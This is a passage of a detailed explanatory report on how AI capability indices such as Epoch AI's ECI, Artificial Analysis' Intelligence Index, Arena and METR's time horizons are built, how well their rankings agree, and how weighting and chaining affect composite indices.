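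The second component gave positive weights to tests of agents, in which a model carries out a task over many steps, and negative weights to tests of vision and to the hardest FrontierMath problems. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, which is why the title refers to "Claudiness". The component was only borderline significant in the parallel analysis, but it is more believable because it matches Anthropic's known emphasis on agentic coding.

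Earlier models' benchmark scores had an even simpler structure. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analyzed 77 base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The first component of their scores captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three captured about 97%. The paper also used weaker models' scores on ordinary benchmarks to accurately predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, which is a quite different kind of task.

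*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. It treats this as a weakness of the benchmarks, many of which measure the same thing. This is a fair objection to all of these studies, because scores on unusual tasks might vary more independently, and no analysis of existing benchmarks can rule that out.

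Maimon and colleagues did find more dimensions, eight in all, in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. They used factor analysis, which resembles PCA but tries to separate the variation tasks share from the variation specific to each task. Their tasks were also more varied, including summarization and ethical judgment. But the number of factors depends heavily on the rule for keeping them, and Maimon and colleagues used a more lenient rule than parallel analysis. The eight skills also did not help predict overall preference. Among the 13 models with Arena ratings, the average of the skill scores had a correlation of 0.73 with the rating, compared with about 0.86 for a plain average of the task scores. Maimon and colleagues attribute the plain average's higher correlation to a few tasks that resemble Arena conversations.

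### One ability, or progress on everything at once

Burnham describes two worlds that could produce these correlations. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but developers improve them all at once because customers want them all. AI has resembled both at times. AlphaGo was superhuman at go and could do nothing else, whereas early language models trained on general web text beat specialized systems at many language tasks.

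The answer affects what readers can infer from an index. A high ECI is a good reason to expect success on untested tasks in the deep world, but in the contingent world it is evidence mainly about the kinds of tasks that developers train for. Burnham regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced math.

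If newer models are better at everything, scores on any two benchmarks will correlate across several years of releases. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks. In his main analysis, which used the 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variance. It still explained 77% after he subtracted the average improvement over time, leaving only how good each model was for its release date.

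*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) made a similar adjustment for 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. The leading factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The uncertainty in this change is large, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point drop.

So release dates explain part of the general component, but probably not most of it. A model that does well in one area compared with others released around the same time tends to do well in other areas too. This doesn't settle Burnham's question, because a developer with more money and computing power could be ahead in every area whichever answer is right.

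Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a proxy for model size. According to Zhu, adjusting for size lowered the average correlation in Kearns's data from 0.64 to 0.48. This fits the deep world somewhat better, since one change, making the model larger, improves many scores. Size is less useful for explaining the scores of current frontier models because developers rarely publish it.

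Benchmarks may disagree partly because models have had different amounts of practice for each one. The most direct evidence on this comes from *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025), which used 61 open models and 24 benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same practice questions before testing it, which required 1,464 fine-tuned versions in all.

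With this step, two benchmarks ranked a random pair of models in the same order about 87% of the time, up from roughly 76% without it. The first component's share rose from 69% to 85%, and reached 93% for models from the Qwen family alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the smaller components in ordinary scores reflect how much training a model has had for each type of task.

On that reading, both worlds are partly right, because models have something close to a single general ability and developers' training choices account for the remaining differences. But the models studied ranged from 70 million to about 14 billion parameters, a wide enough range that the larger ones would be better at nearly everything, and most of the tests were multiple-choice. The leading commercial models are harder to study this way because some providers restrict fine-tuning. Customers who use a model as released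 also get its uneven preparation, so the differences that fine-tuning removes still matter to them.

**Specialization.** Krakauer argues that the general component has weakened as developers have specialized. It explained 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven from the following six months. If that decline is real, a single scale describes recent models less well than older ones, which would be a serious problem for a long series. But with seven models in each period, one unusual release could cause much of the drop. A further fall to 64% after September 2024 is based on only four models. The parallel analysis did not support keeping the second component in any sample large enough to test.

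He also finds that, after he removes the first component, most pairs of benchmarks correlate negatively, with an average of −0.24. The average would be close to −0.25 with or without the trade-off between abilities that he infers from it. This is because the five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so what remains of each model's scores must add up to about zero. The few positive correlations are more informative, such as 0.59 between the remainders for MATH and GPQA Diamond, and 0.53 between those for GSM8K and the coding test HumanEval. They suggest that models of the same general level still differ somewhat in whether they are better at hard reasoning or routine execution.

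### How much the extra scores add

A practical test of using several scores is whether they predict a missing benchmark result better than one score does. Zhu held out four benchmarks of professional and agentic work, including GDPval, one at a time, and predicted each from the other eleven. The average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variation in the held-out scores, while three factors accounted for 81%.

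The three factors explain about a sixth of the variation that the average left unexplained. This improvement appeared with linear models, which fitted best, but reversed with methods based on decision trees. The factors also improved predictions for most of the other eight benchmarks, so the improvement is not limited to economic tasks. The scores do seem to have more than one dimension, but the first provides most of the predictive power.

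### Indices with several scores

The outside project that extended the Bayesian ECI to four dimensions, published in September 2026, shows what a multidimensional index can offer and what it costs. It includes nine groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. Its formula gives every test-taker four abilities instead of one:

expected score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ − d)))

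Here g is the score from guessing, d is the benchmark's difficulty, each a is an ability, and each w is how much that ability counts on the benchmark. A strong ability can make up for a weak one. The project's team named the four axes after the benchmarks that depend most on each: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering.

The index can represent both people who find ARC-AGI easy and models that find GPQA easy. It also predicted held-out scores much better than a one-dimensional version on the same benchmarks. Some of that gain presumably comes from the human test-takers, whom a single scale describes badly, so it may overstate the benefit of using several dimensions to compare models.

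The difficulty is the lack of data. Only 6% of the score matrix has entries, and a typical test-taker has about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. Without further assumptions, repeated runs found different axes. The team therefore added two priors:

- A group of experts must be at least as good as a group of skilled generalists on every axis, and a committee at least as good as one of its members.
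- Each new release in a model family is probably better than the last, especially after a long gap. The data can override this.

With only the human ordering, the runs still disagreed on the axes. With both priors, they agreed on the axes, but four of the ten runs placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently on the agentic axis. The choice between the two solutions affects basic conclusions, such as whether the best models have passed average people in fluid intelligence. They probably have in the majority solution, but they haven't in the minority one.

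The four-axis index's prior about model families complicates measuring progress because it assumes some improvement from the start. When a model has few scores, part of its apparent gain comes from that assumption. Ho and colleagues' fit, by contrast, does not use release dates.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* takes a more cautious approach. It keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general ECI and re-estimates each model's capability using only its scores in one domain, such as math or software. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a Math ECI of 160 does as well on math as one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160. A model needs scores on only two benchmarks in a domain to qualify, so some of the estimates are noisy. For the cybersecurity version, Epoch AI added 34 benchmarks because the general index has almost none in that domain.

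These indices have confirmed part of Burnham's result but also shown that it may not last. In Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude score higher on software and lower on math than their general ECI would suggest. But the Math ECIs of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are within a point of their general ECIs. Developers can evidently correct a weakness, so a second dimension based on 2025 models might describe 2027 models poorly.

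Domain-specific ECIs can reveal a sudden jump in one domain, or a model family whose score in a domain moves from below its general ECI to above it. But they can't show whether math has improved faster than software. Every version uses the same two anchors as the general ECI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so the gain between them is always exactly 20 points. If GPT-5's advance had been twice as large in math as in software, both indices would still show 20 points.

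The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, rates AI on nine separate scales instead of averaging benchmark scores. These AI Capability Indicators, introduced in 2025, cover human abilities such as language, social interaction, problem solving and creativity. Each scale has five levels, from problems that AI has already solved to performance that matches every aspect of the human ability. Experts place the current state of the art on each scale using benchmarks, competitions and studies of individual systems, and rely on their own judgment where no good test exists.

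This lets the OECD cover abilities that the ECI can't, such as social interaction and the control of robots. Like Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score, the scales are tied to human abilities, so they shouldn't need replacing every few years. The separate scores are also useful because an average of the nine levels would hide which abilities matter for which jobs. In a later study of occupations, the OECD (2026) found that language and reasoning systems affect some jobs most, while robotics and machine vision affect others.

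But five levels are too coarse to show progress from one year to the next, and the ratings quickly become outdated. The experts finalized the first set in November 2024. OECD's *From PISA to AI* says reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 would not be assessed until the next edition, which the organization planned to begin in early 2026.

### The reply from defenders of one number

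Defenders of a single index mostly concede that models have different strengths. Epoch AI compares the ECI to an IQ test, meant to capture a broad ability rather than particular skills. Ho and colleagues point out that their single number predicts benchmark scores well despite the exceptions, and Zhu's figure of 77% supports their point.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that users can't simply rely on the benchmark closest to their own needs. Benchmarks that supposedly test the same thing often disagree. Before fine-tuning, two math tests agreed on only about 78% of model pairs. No benchmark matches a real application exactly, so users depend on results carrying over to their own task. Many users also fine-tune a model for their own purpose, which changes its scores.

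For a long series, the shortage of data is probably the better argument. Separate scores divide an already sparse matrix, and each one needs its own overlap between old and new tests. In the four-axis index, for example, the benchmarks that most purely define the legacy question-answering axis had no results for models released after mid-2024, so current models' positions on that axis come mostly from the priors. A single scale can use coding and science results to connect the same models to older ones, provided that the abilities rise together. A buyer comparing this month's models doesn't need that connection and loses little by looking at separate scores.

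## How the published indices compare

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on the ECI and, according to Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, on the Intelligence Index. It ranked eighth on Arena's text leaderboard that month (Arena, 2026). Gemini 4 Carbon was first, and Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, was seventh.

### Arena and LiveBench

Arena, formerly LMArena, had collected 9.2 million votes on 427 models for its text leaderboard by then. It turns them into ratings with a Bradley–Terry model, which finds the strengths that best explain all the votes at once:

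log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + bias corrections

The corrections matter because the votes come from different kinds of comparison. In May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into contests between two random models. Voters in these chats favored the model on the left. A model also had an advantage if the earlier answers in the conversation came from its own developer's models. Arena added a term to the formula for each bias. The prompts in these chats were also longer, harder and more often about coding, so the mix of tasks behind the ratings changed too.

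Arena describes its text leaderboard as a test of everyday chat, where the leading models are hard to tell apart. First and tenth place were 26 points apart in November, so the leader would win about 54% of votes against the tenth model. Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and Fable 5.2 had 1,502, but they are about 19 points apart on the ECI. That is nearly the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Voters may not notice the difference in ability on everyday prompts, or they may care more about style.

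LiveBench uses questions with checkable answers and replaces them regularly, so that models are less likely to have seen them in training. Its headline score averages the results across categories such as reasoning, coding and mathematics. Aigazine's *Claude 4.5 Opus Tops LiveBench Rankings with 76.20 Global Score* reported that Claude Opus 4.5 led with 76.2 after LiveBench was overhauled in late 2025. The model's category scores ranged from 63.3 in agentic coding to 94.5 in mathematics. The seventh-ranked model's overall score was less than three points lower than Claude's.

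### The main indices side by side

| Index | What goes in | Who runs the tests | How scores are combined | Unit | What happens at a revision | Published uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Scores on 41 benchmarks | Epoch AI, benchmark creators and model developers | One capability per model, fitted to all scores | Points, with two models fixed at 130 and 150 | Epoch AI refits every model | 90% interval per model |
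| Intelligence Index | Nine tests | Artificial Analysis | Weighted average | Points out of 100 | New tests or weights; listed models get new scores | One general estimate |
| Arena text ratings | Votes between two anonymous answers | The site's users | Bradley–Terry model | Elo points | Arena refits the ratings, sometimes with new kinds of votes | Interval per model |
| LiveBench | Questions with checkable answers | LiveBench | Average across categories | Percent | New questions, so a new series | None with the headline scores |
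| METR time horizon | About 230 tasks, mostly in software | METR | Logistic curve of success against human time | Hours of human work | METR re-estimates some of the models | 95% interval per model |

Index revisions vary greatly in size. Between an earlier version of Epoch AI's ECI dataset and the September 2026 version, GPT-5.4's score rose from 156.2 to 156.5, and the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 each changed by 0.1. GPT-5.4's interval narrowed from ten points to less than four.

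The Intelligence Index changed much more over the summer. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) lists the scores from 7 June, under version 4.0. LLMBase's *AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)*, which copies the firm's data, lists the scores from mid-August, under version 4.1.1. Between the two dates, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0.4 points ahead of GPT-5.4 to 5.4 points behind it. The overall order was more stable, with a rank correlation of 0.92 for the top 13 models in June.

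When METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January, it re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) explains that some of the rest were no longer available and others would have needed major changes to the software that runs them. Fixing an error can also change a model's time horizon without new tests. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) notes that Opus 4.6 went from about 14.5 hours to 12.0 after METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting.

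### How closely the rankings agree

The next table lists twelve models that appear on at least three leaderboards. The ECI values come from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026. The Intelligence Index scores come from LLMBase's mid-August list and are for each model's highest listed effort. The places on Arena's text leaderboard are those of 8 April, taken from MUFG's *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026). The last column gives 13 August values from Agent Arena, a separate leaderboard on which Arena (2026) rates models as agents, using signals such as task completion and tool reliability.

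| Model | Released | ECI | Intelligence Index | Place on Arena text | Agent Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 63.1 | – | +12.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 60.9 | – | +10.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.7 | 56.3 | – | +8.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 157.7 | 57.3 | – | +9.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 156.5 | 53.1 | 6 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 44.9 | 1 | – |
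| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 154.6 | 47.7 | 3 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 40.6 | 5 | – |
| Grok 4.20 | February 2026 | 152.1 | 38.0 | 7 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 151.7 | 38.7 | 10 | – |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 150.9 | 41.0 | 14 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 41.9 | 11 | – |

If d is the difference between a model's ranks on two indices and n is the number of models, the rank correlation is:

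rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Across all twelve models, the ECI and the Intelligence Index have a rank correlation of 0.87. For the eight older models, which also have Arena places, the results are:

| Pair of indices | Rank correlation, eight models |
|---|---|
| ECI and Arena text | 0.83 |
| ECI and Intelligence Index | 0.57 |
| Intelligence Index and Arena text | 0.40 |

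With only eight models, a correlation below about 0.74 could plausibly be due to chance, and only the first result exceeds this threshold. That result depends on which version of Grok 4.20 is used. Arena listed several, and using the highest-placed one instead of the reasoning version lowers the correlation from 0.83 to 0.71.

LiveBench agrees less with the ECI. Six of the models that Aigazine lists also have an ECI, and the rank correlation is 0.31. Most of the disagreement comes from Opus 4.5, which is first of the six on LiveBench and fifth on the ECI.

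METR's horizons are too few to correlate with the other columns, but they can be compared for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, which both have an ECI of 150.0. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The original estimate for Opus 4.5 was more than twice that, at 4 hours and 49 minutes. This fits Claude's usual strength in software, but the 95% interval for Opus 4.5, quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, ran from 1 hour and 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, a range that includes GPT-5's horizon.

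### Whether models a year apart create the agreement

The correlation of 0.87 could come mostly from differences in the models' ages. The 52 models on both the LLMBase and Epoch AI lists, released between September 2025 and August 2026, provide a larger sample for checking this.

| Models compared | Number | Rank correlation of ECI and Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| All | 52 | 0.87 |
| Released November 2025 to February 2026 | 11 | 0.67 |
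| Released March and April 2026 | 13 | 0.83 |
| Released May and June 2026 | 10 | 0.93 |
| Released July and August 2026 | 17 | 0.84 |
| ECI between 154.4 and 156.2, any release date | 10 | 0.22 |

Within most of the short periods, the correlation is about as high as across the whole year. Age therefore explains little of the agreement in this sample. What matters more is the spread in ability, because developers release small, cheap models alongside their best ones, and both indices can tell those apart. Among the ten models within two ECI points of one another, the agreement nearly disappears. (LLMBase's list covers only the 100 highest-scoring configurations. Adding weaker models would probably raise the overall correlation.)

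Release date explains much of the disagreement between the two indices on those ten models. The ECI puts all ten at about the same level, but the Intelligence Index scores the three from February 2026 (GPT-5.3 Codex, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) between 44.9 and 47.7, and the seven released from April onward between 52.0 and 60.9.

The June revision of the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis described as a shift toward agentic workloads, accounts for at least part of this. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 0.1 points behind Opus 4.7 before the revision and 7.3 points behind in August. Newer models may be better at agentic work, or developers may have tuned them for the kinds of tests that the index uses. These scores aren't enough to separate the two explanations, although GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI built for agentic coding, also lost 8.1 points over the summer, while Opus 4.7 lost 2.3.

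### GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8

The ECI and the Intelligence Index ranked GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in opposite orders. On the ECI, GPT-5.5 scored 158.7 (90% interval 156.4 to 161.5) and Opus 4.8 scored 157.7 (155.6 to 159.8). On the Intelligence Index, Opus 4.8 led by 57.3 to 56.3.

Neither lead is large enough to mean much. If the errors in the two ECI values were independent and roughly normal, there would be about a 68% chance that GPT-5.5 is really ahead. In November, Bogaart and colleagues used Epoch AI's newer Bayesian method and gave GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance for Claude Fable 5.1. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, listed Astra and Opus 5.5 at 169 and Fable 5.1 at 166. A three-point lead therefore seems to be strong evidence that one model is more capable, while a one-point lead is closer to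 a tie.

Artificial Analysis has estimated the 95% confidence interval of its index at less than ±1%, from repeated runs of certain models. If each score could be off by as much as one point, a one-point gap between two models could easily be due to chance. The effort setting can also change a model's score by more than a point, as with GPT-5.5, which scores 56.3 at its highest setting and 54.7 at the next one down.

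There are still differences in content that could produce a small but real reversal:

- **Office work.** The Intelligence Index included GDPval-AA, which produces Elo ratings. The ECI leaves out Elo-style benchmarks because its formula needs scores between 0 and 1, as Epoch AI explains.
- **Agents.** Opus 4.8 was also slightly ahead on Agent Arena, so a greater share of agentic tests would probably favor it. The extra weight that the Intelligence Index gave them in June can't explain its lead, though, because it was already 1.2 points ahead under version 4.0.
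- **Mathematics.** The ECI includes FrontierMath, while the Intelligence Index dropped its competition mathematics test in January. Claude's usual weakness in math would therefore count against it more on the ECI, though it had nearly disappeared by Opus 4.7.

Any of these could explain the gap, because a ten-point difference on a test with a weight of 10% moves the Intelligence Index by one point. Without evidence that the gap is real, though, it is safer to treat the two models as tied.

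Gemini 3 Pro leads GLM-5.2 by one point on the ECI, again close to a tie, but GLM-5.2 leads by 12 points on the Intelligence Index. Chance variation between runs can't account for a gap that large. GLM-5.2 is clearly better on that set of tests, though someone using it for different work might not notice an advantage.

### Which index suits which question

The Intelligence Index is the most useful starting point for choosing a model because it covers current models and includes component scores and costs. In version 4.3, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53. Artificial Analysis reported that Fable 5.1 was better at long business projects and scientific coding, while Astra was better at command-line tasks and automating workflows. Astra cost $3.26 per task, compared with $7.63 for Fable 5.1. These details are more helpful than the total score. For a general chatbot, Arena's votes are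 closer to the intended use.

The ECI is better for judging whether a new model is a real advance, since it provides an interval for each model and can give the probability that one is ahead of another. The Intelligence Index is a useful second opinion because Artificial Analysis runs all its tests under similar conditions. METR's horizon is no longer much help for this purpose, because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable and Metavert found in October that the newest frontier models had no published horizon it could include.

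For **comparing across years**, the ECI is again the better choice, along with the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis created for this purpose. Announced Intelligence Index scores aren't comparable across versions. METR's horizons cover 2019 to early 2026 and are a good alternative for software tasks. Arena also keeps old and new models on one scale, but its scores reflect voters' preferences and can stay almost flat while models improve at harder work.

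A regulator may only need to know whether a model is above or below a legal threshold. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) designed a test for this purpose under the EU's AI Act in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*. The test combines public benchmarks using weights from a principal component analysis, then compares a model's combined score with that of a reference model (GPT-4o in their example). The proposal includes measures against developers deliberately scoring low to avoid regulation.

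Two of the suggested benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, no longer distinguish between the best models. This matters little if the threshold stays near GPT-4o, because the tests only have to distinguish between models around that level. If the regulator chose a current frontier model as the reference, it would need harder tests. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks and threshold every six months.

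## How much influence each benchmark has on an index

Artificial Analysis publishes the weight of every test in its Intelligence Index, while Epoch AI doesn't assign any weights in the ECI. A reader can't tell how much a particular benchmark affects either index. Statisticians and economists have studied this problem mainly in rankings of countries and universities.

### Nominal and effective weights

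Suppose an index gives two benchmarks equal weight:

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 40% | 67 |
| B | 92% | 52% | 72 |
| C | 90% | 64% | 77 |

The index ranks the models in the same order as Test 2 and in the opposite order to Test 1. Both tests have a nominal weight of 50%, but scores span only 4 points on Test 1, compared with 24 on Test 2. Test 1 would need about 86% of the weight to decide the order.

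An old formula from psychological testing expresses this as a percentage:

effective weight = covariance of (nominal weight × score) with the index / variance of the index

Effective weights add up to 100%. Here they are −20% for Test 1 and 120% for Test 2. The negative value means that models with higher scores on Test 1 have a lower index.

*Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) objects that a negative number can't be a share of the variance. It prefers the "main effect", which is the average percentage by which the variance of the index would fall if one component were the same for everyone. When the relationship between the component and the index is a straight line, the main effect equals the squared correlation between the two. It is never negative, and it also works for curved relationships. But it ignores direction, so both tests in the example have a main effect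 of 100%.

In one paper's example, a university dean gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration. If publication scores have seven times the variance of each of the other two, and the three are uncorrelated, publications account for 78% of the variance in the index. (The paper gives 1.6% for each of the others, but the three shares must add up to 100%, so the correct figure is 11%.) Converting all three to z-scores removes this imbalance.

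Converting scores to z-scores and weighting them equally doesn't remove the effect of correlations on how much each component influences an index. For example, if an index combines teaching, administration and publications in this way, and teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other but none with publications, then teaching and administration each have a main effect (the share of the index's variance a component explains by itself) of 66%, compared with 23% for publications. Similarly, in an AI index with two similar coding tests and one vision test, each coding test would have more influence than the vision test.

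Effective weights also depend on which models are compared. GPQA Diamond would have a large effective weight in an index covering every model since GPT-4, but almost none in an index covering only the leading models of 2026.

### Stated and actual importance in published rankings

Paruolo and colleagues calculated main effects for several well-known rankings. The last column below converts them to shares of their total, so that they are easier to compare with the weights:

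| Ranking | Component | Nominal weight | Share of main effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Development Index, 2009 | Income per person | 33% | 26% |
| | School enrollment | 11% | 25% |
| Times Higher Education universities, 2008 | Survey of academics | 40% | 36% |
| | Survey of employers | 10% | 24% |
| | Teachers per student | 20% | 9% |
| Shanghai universities, 2008 | Alumni with Nobel Prizes or Fields Medals | 10% | 14% |
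| | Articles in *Nature* and *Science* | 20% | 19% |

The number of teachers per student was the main measure of teaching in the Times Higher Education ranking, but it had less than half its stated importance.

Compilers often can't make each component's influence match its stated importance by choosing better weights. In four of the five indices that Paruolo and colleagues tested, no set of positive weights would have achieved this, because of the correlations between the components.

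The four components of the Human Development Index (HDI) had an average correlation of 0.74, and Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic". AI benchmarks are about as closely related, with a median rank correlation of 0.73 in Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*. Changing the weights should therefore make little difference when an index compares a weak model with a strong one. It should matter more for closely matched models, because their order varies much more from benchmark to benchmark.

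### Weights as exchange rates

In a weighted average, the nominal weights determine exactly how much of a gain in one component makes up for a loss in another. In the Intelligence Index, a gain of 100 Elo points on the office-work test AA-Briefcase adds 0.75 points, the same as 75 more correct answers out of 1,000 on HLE-Diamond. It is easier to debate whether that exchange rate is sensible than whether office work deserves 15% and expert questions 10%.

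The best-known argument about such exchange rates concerns the HDI, which the United Nations Development Programme has published since 1990. It combines life expectancy, education and income, each rescaled to between 0 and 1. Until 2010 it was their arithmetic mean, which lets a high value in one component fully offset a low value in another. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, illustrates the problem with two countries, one scoring 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and the other scoring 6 on all of them. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but the first has a geometric mean of 2.14 and the second has a geometric mean of 6.

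The HDI switched to the geometric mean in 2010. *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2011) calculated how much extra income per person would offset the loss of one year of life expectancy. The amount was $0.51 a year in Zimbabwe, the poorest country on the list, and about $9,000 in the richest countries. The highest figure was more than 17,000 times the lowest, although average income differed by a factor of only 460.

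The formula explains the low figure. With the same ranges for rescaling, the change of mean has this effect:

new value of a year of life = old value × (income component / life expectancy component)

Zimbabwe's income component was close to zero, so a tiny rise in income made up for losing a year of life. The switch lowered the value of a year of life in all but eight of the 169 countries.

A geometric mean of AI benchmarks would involve similar trade-offs between scores. If a model scored 5% on one test and 80% on another, a gain from 5% to 6% would offset a fall from 80% to 67%.

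Francisco Rodríguez, a defender of the HDI, considered it "incorrect" even to calculate these exchange rates. In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Ravallion (2010) replies that Rodríguez also criticized the old index for letting components substitute perfectly for one another, which is itself a complaint about exchange rates. Ravallion's reply seems logically right to me, but sensible exchange rates don't guarantee a sensible ranking.

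Zambrano (2017), in *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, found that the alternative index Ravallion preferred had more reasonable exchange rates than the HDI but ranked countries less reasonably. Anyone compiling an index therefore has to check both its exchange rates and its rankings.

### Varying every choice

In *Mashup Indices of Development* (2011), Ravallion calls an index a "mashup" if its maker can choose the components and weights freely because no theory dictates them. GDP is not a mashup because market prices supply its weights. Most composite AI indices are mashups. Ravallion wants makers of mashups to state the trade-offs between components that their weights imply, and to test whether the rankings survive other reasonable choices.

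The OECD handbook explains how to run such a test, using an index of technological achievement in 23 countries. A computer calculates the index many times. For each run it randomly picks:

- a way to fill in missing data
- a normalization method
- one indicator to leave out, or none
- a weighting method, and one of 20 experts to supply the weights where the method needs them
- an arithmetic mean, a geometric mean, or a method that only counts the indicators on which one country beats another.

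The compiler then publishes the range of ranks for each country instead of a single rank.

The choice of aggregation method alone can greatly change a ranking. With equal weights, South Korea came 5th by the arithmetic mean, 9th by the counting method and 16th by the geometric mean. The geometric mean heavily penalizes uneven scores, and South Korea had over four times Finland's figure for patents but only about a fortieth of Finland's figure for the internet.

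An AI index could publish ranges in the same way. For version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index, the ranges would probably have shown that either Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra could be first. But the width of the ranges depends on which alternatives the compiler considers reasonable. A ranking can also be stable even if the index measures the wrong thing.

### Replacing the basket

Price statisticians have to deal with a changing set of components as well as with weights. *Inflation measurement with high-frequency data* (Fox, Levell and O'Connell, 2025) studied household purchases of groceries and other everyday goods from 2012 to 2019. In the last month, only 32% of spending went on products that people had also bought in the first month.

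A chained index solves this by comparing each month only with the month before, using products on sale in both, and multiplying the monthly changes together. The risk is chain drift, in which the index does not return to its starting value even though prices have returned to theirs.

For example, suppose shoppers spend equal amounts on two goods. One goes on sale at half price for a month, and its share of spending rises to 80% as people stock up. The next month its price returns to normal, and its share falls to 20% because people still have plenty at home. The Törnqvist formula, a standard choice, weights each price change by the average of the shares before and after it. The price cut gets a weight of 65% and lowers the index by 36%. The price increase gets a weight of 50% and raises the index by 41%. The index ends at 90 instead of 100, even though both prices are back where they started.

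In Fox and colleagues' data, a monthly chained index showed prices falling by 16% over the eight years, while a method free of chain drift showed them rising by 2.5%. When they joined drift-free indices from shorter periods, some drift remained, and high product turnover was the best predictor of it. Official indices can drift much less. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found only small amounts of drift in its own chained index between 1999 and 2017 (*"Chain drift" in the Chained Consumer Price Index*, 2021).

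AI benchmarks are replaced very often, so a chained AI index could overstate progress. Developers might train for a test while it is in the index and neglect that skill afterward, in which case the chain would include the gain but miss the later decline. Running an early test on recent models, as Nordhaus did with arithmetic on a modern computer, would help to detect this, but only if the test still has room for higher scores.

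The drift-free methods compare every month with every other month, so new data can change old figures. Statistical agencies usually avoid revising published inflation rates, so they join results from overlapping periods, which brings back some drift. Like the drift-free methods, the ECI fits all its data together, so new data can change its old values.

### The weights inside a latent scale

The OECD handbook warns that equal weighting "does not mean 'no weights'", and the same is true when a statistical model determines the weights. In the ECI, a benchmark has more influence on a model's estimated capability if its score responds strongly to capability and contains little noise.

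If p is the expected score, one more ECI point raises it by slope × p(1 − p). Under Epoch AI's formula, the standard deviation of the score is 2 × noise × √(p(1 − p)). Dividing the first quantity by the second and squaring the result gives the benchmark's information about the model, if the beta distribution is treated as roughly normal:

information = slope² × p(1 − p) / (4 × noise²)

The model's estimated capability is then approximately an average of the capabilities implied by its separate scores, weighted by their information.

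ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so at equal scores and equal noise, ARC-AGI has about seven times as much influence ((0.21/0.08)² ≈ 6.9). If the noise is 10 percentage points, a score of 50% on ARC-AGI alone would give a capability estimate with a standard error of 1.9 ECI points, compared with 5 for the same score on WeirdML.

Suppose a model scores 50% on ARC-AGI and 66% on WeirdML. The first score implies an ECI of 145.4 and the second an ECI of about 154. A plain average would be nearly 150, but the weighted estimate is about 146.4.

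ARC-AGI's steep slope makes it a precise test within a narrow range of capability. That is a good statistical reason to give its visual puzzles more weight, but it doesn't show how valuable the skill is, and nobody at Epoch AI decided that visual puzzles matter seven times as much as machine learning tasks.

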